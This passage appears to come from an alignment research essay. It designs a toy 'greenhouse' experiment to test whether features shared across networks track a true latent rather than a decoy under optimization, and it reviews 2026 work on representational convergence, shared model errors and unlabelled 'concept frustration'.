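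With few repetitions, chance can easily look like a finding. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times with each of two rewards and measured how strongly its behaviour depended on its stated reasoning. With one reward the results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, a wider spread than the difference in results between the two rewards. In the greenhouse, if the difference between shared and model-specific features has a standard deviation of 0.5 across worlds, testing 160 worlds gives an 80 percent chance of detecting an average difference of 0.11. With ten worlds, the average difference would have to be 0.44 to have the same chance of being detected.

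*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) is a good example to follow for record-keeping. It reports 72 training runs, covering six kinds of world model on four tasks with three paired seeds, and identifies the three kinds chosen in advance for testing with a planner. It also splits the prediction error into a part common to all candidate actions and a part that differs between them. The greenhouse experiment should split its error the same way, because a network that reads two degrees too high for every plan still picks the best one.

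Before the main run, the experimenter should test the code on separate pilot worlds, discard the pilot results, and publish the predictions along with every threshold. Ideally, the experimenter would also run the whole analysis with the labels "shared" and "model-specific" shuffled, to confirm that it then finds nothing.

### What each view predicts

The table sets out the original hypothesis and two alternatives. A difference counts as meaningful here if it is at least 15% of the largest possible gain.

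| | Sharing is a sign of robustness | Sharing adds nothing once accuracy is equal | Networks share the same shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, follows the temperature | Best of the four | Same as model-specific | Good, but people without the true temperature can't pick these out |
| Model-specific, follows the temperature | Clearly worse than shared | Same as shared | About as good as shared |
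| Shared, follows something else | Rare, and better than model-specific | Same as model-specific | Common, with little or no real gain |
| Model-specific, follows something else | Worst of the four | Same as shared | Little or no real gain |
| Result that would refute it | Shared features are not meaningfully better in either column | A meaningful difference in either column | Shared features rarely follow the lamp even where its signal is strongest, or those that do still gain most of the available heat |

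To support the middle view, the whole confidence interval for the difference has to lie between −0.15 and 0.15, since failing to find a difference is not enough. Running 160 worlds would make such an interval possible if the true difference is close to zero.

The evidence so far gives some reason to expect the third view to do well in worlds with strong light meters. The first view has its best chance if networks respond erratically, and differently from one another, to readings far outside their training range. Shared features that follow the temperature would then have an advantage only under heavy optimization.

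### From planted variables to human concepts

Whether a clear result also applies to a concept such as honesty, which has no stored true value, depends partly on how much large models have in common, which researchers still dispute.

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the best-known claim on the subject, holds that models converge on a common representation of reality as they become more capable. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that making networks wider or deeper can by itself raise similarity scores. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, although models still tended to agree on which items are close neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the correction itself may have caused the disappearance, because Gröger, Wen and Brbić applied it to the highest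 score over many layers. Whether overall structure converges therefore remains an open question.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) provides the most encouraging evidence for transfer. The researchers used 50 dimensions per model to summarize how each of 162 vision models groups 22,248 photographs, then scored how consistently each dimension reappears in the other models. Participants looked at the photographs that scored highest on a dimension and judged whether they had anything in common. They found nothing in common for 78 percent of the least shared dimensions, but for only 4 percent of the most shared ones. Models with more widely shared dimensions also predicted human similarity judgments better.

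So shared features in vision models seem closer to human concepts. But the raters saw ordinary photographs, not images a search produced to maximize a dimension. A lamp feature would pass the same test, because the ordinary days that score highest on it are nearly all warm.

*An Ontology of Representations*, an essay on the limits of universality, attributes agreement between models to similarities in their data and design. Current models learn from photographs and text that people made, with instruments built for human senses, about things that interested them. The networks also have similar built-in preferences, such as for simple and smooth functions. On this account, models converge on the statistics of the world at human scale, and a model trained only on cosmological data or protein folding might learn quite different concepts. The essay similarly argues that energy and volume summarize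 the gas in Wentworth's example only after someone has decided which microscopic differences to ignore.

The essay argues that training on all these kinds of data together might not restore convergence, because the combined data would still come from human instruments and choices, and because physics itself uses different concepts at different scales without a smooth path between them. That may be too pessimistic about physics, but to pursue a human concept, an AI system needs to share human concepts, not to have found the only correct description of nature. The essay accepts that training on human data may achieve this. However, such training would not guarantee that the agreement survives a change in training or extends to cases that appear in nobody's data.

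Researchers can at least estimate how much error real models share. *Wrong Together* (2026) studied language models that simulate people's answers to questions in different countries. All the models shared 58 percent of the variance in their errors, and 65 percent of that shared variance was constant across countries. Subtracting a correction estimated from seven countries reduced the average error in other countries from 0.194 to 0.129. By these figures, about 38 percent of the error variance is a fixed bias that a few trusted answers can remove. Another 20 percent is shared but varies between countries, so a search for the country with the highest score could exploit it, and adding more models would not average it away.

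A comment on *Natural Latents* points out that people often care about things that typical sensors come nowhere near determining, and no amount of agreement can overcome this limit. The theory applies well to the greenhouse temperature because that temperature can be worked out from any corner, but there may be no set of readings that determines whether a patient is better off.

### Concepts that nobody has labelled

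The designer of a greenhouse has a complete list of its latents. People who label data for a large model can label only the concepts they think of, and the model may use others. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where an unlabelled concept makes the labelled ones relate to each other in unexpected ways.

Parisini and colleagues' main example is a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by two distances, one to the North Pole and one to the South Pole. Normally, one shrinks as the other grows. They measure both distances along a sphere at the traveller's depth, so digging makes both shrink. At half the Earth's radius, they are half as long as at the surface. The traveller has no concept of depth, so this looks like a contradiction. A search with a similarly incomplete list of concepts, given the goal of reducing the distance to the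 North Pole, could meet it by digging.

Two labelled concepts and one unlabelled direction found by a sparse autoencoder form three pairs, each positively or negatively related. The three are frustrated if the product of these signs is negative. In the example, all three relations are negative, since greater depth goes with a shorter distance to each pole. Parisini and colleagues measure the relations with a similarity score that gives more weight to directions that affect the model's answer. In 50 simulations, this score distinguished a round Earth from a flat one, while ordinary similarity did not.

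They then planted known and unknown concepts in 60 kinds of artificial data, with ten random seeds for each. A concept bottleneck model had to predict the labelled concepts first and base its answer on those alone. Frustration made both its answers and its predictions of the labelled concepts less accurate. An unrestricted network was about as accurate with frustration as when the unknown concepts reinforced the known ones, so frustration had not made the task itself harder.

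Their formula for the best possible accuracy shows how large the cost can be. In a simple case, one labelled concept has a variance of 1 and contributes to the answer with a weight of 1. An unlabelled concept changes that weight by 0.5 through its correlation with the labelled one, and everything else that affects the answer has a variance of 0.5. The best accuracy is then

½ + (1/π) × arctan(√(w²/0.5))

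where w is the combined weight. It is 86 percent if the unlabelled concept reinforces the labelled one (w = 1.5), 80 percent if they are unrelated (w = 1) and 70 percent if the unlabelled concept works against it (w = 0.5).

Two tests used real data. One involved detecting sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, where positive and negative sentiment are opposites but both rise with intensity. The other involved telling gulls from terns by their plumage and shape. In both, adding the missing third concept to the labels reduced the frustration between the other two. The evidence is weak, because each p-value was 0.0488, just under the usual limit of 0.05, and came from ten training runs whose data largely overlapped. The measure also uses the most frustrating direction among many, so some frustration is likely by chance.

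These experiments did not test optimization against a concept, but they suggest a useful addition to the greenhouse. The experimenter could hide some planted latents from whoever chooses and labels the features, then test whether a high frustration score predicts which features fail under optimization. If it did, researchers would have a warning sign that they could also calculate for a large model.

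### Why failure in a toy world counts

The strongest reason to run the comparison is that a negative result carries over to language models better than a positive one. If counting how many networks share a feature can't distinguish the temperature from a lamp in a world with a handful of hidden variables, perfect records and 40 networks to compare, there is little reason to trust the same count in a language model. Several methods of recovering hidden causes have already failed a similar test on the optical bench, a simple physical device.

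A failure should count toward this argument only in toy worlds where the training data contain enough information to distinguish the temperature from the lamp. The experimenter can repeat the comparison with networks of several sizes to test the objection that small networks are too weak to converge. If shared lamp features become rarer as the networks grow, the objection gains support.

Success would justify a harder test. One option is to plant a target and a decoy in real photographs or text, as *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* did with coloured digits, and to use large pretrained models instead of small ones. Another is to choose a target that large models already represent and a program can check exactly, such as whether code passes its tests. Language models share representations they don't use. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found a similarity of 0.875 between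 models in the layers before they settle on an answer, but only 0.274 in the layers after. Tests on large models should therefore also check whether changing a shared feature changes what the model does.
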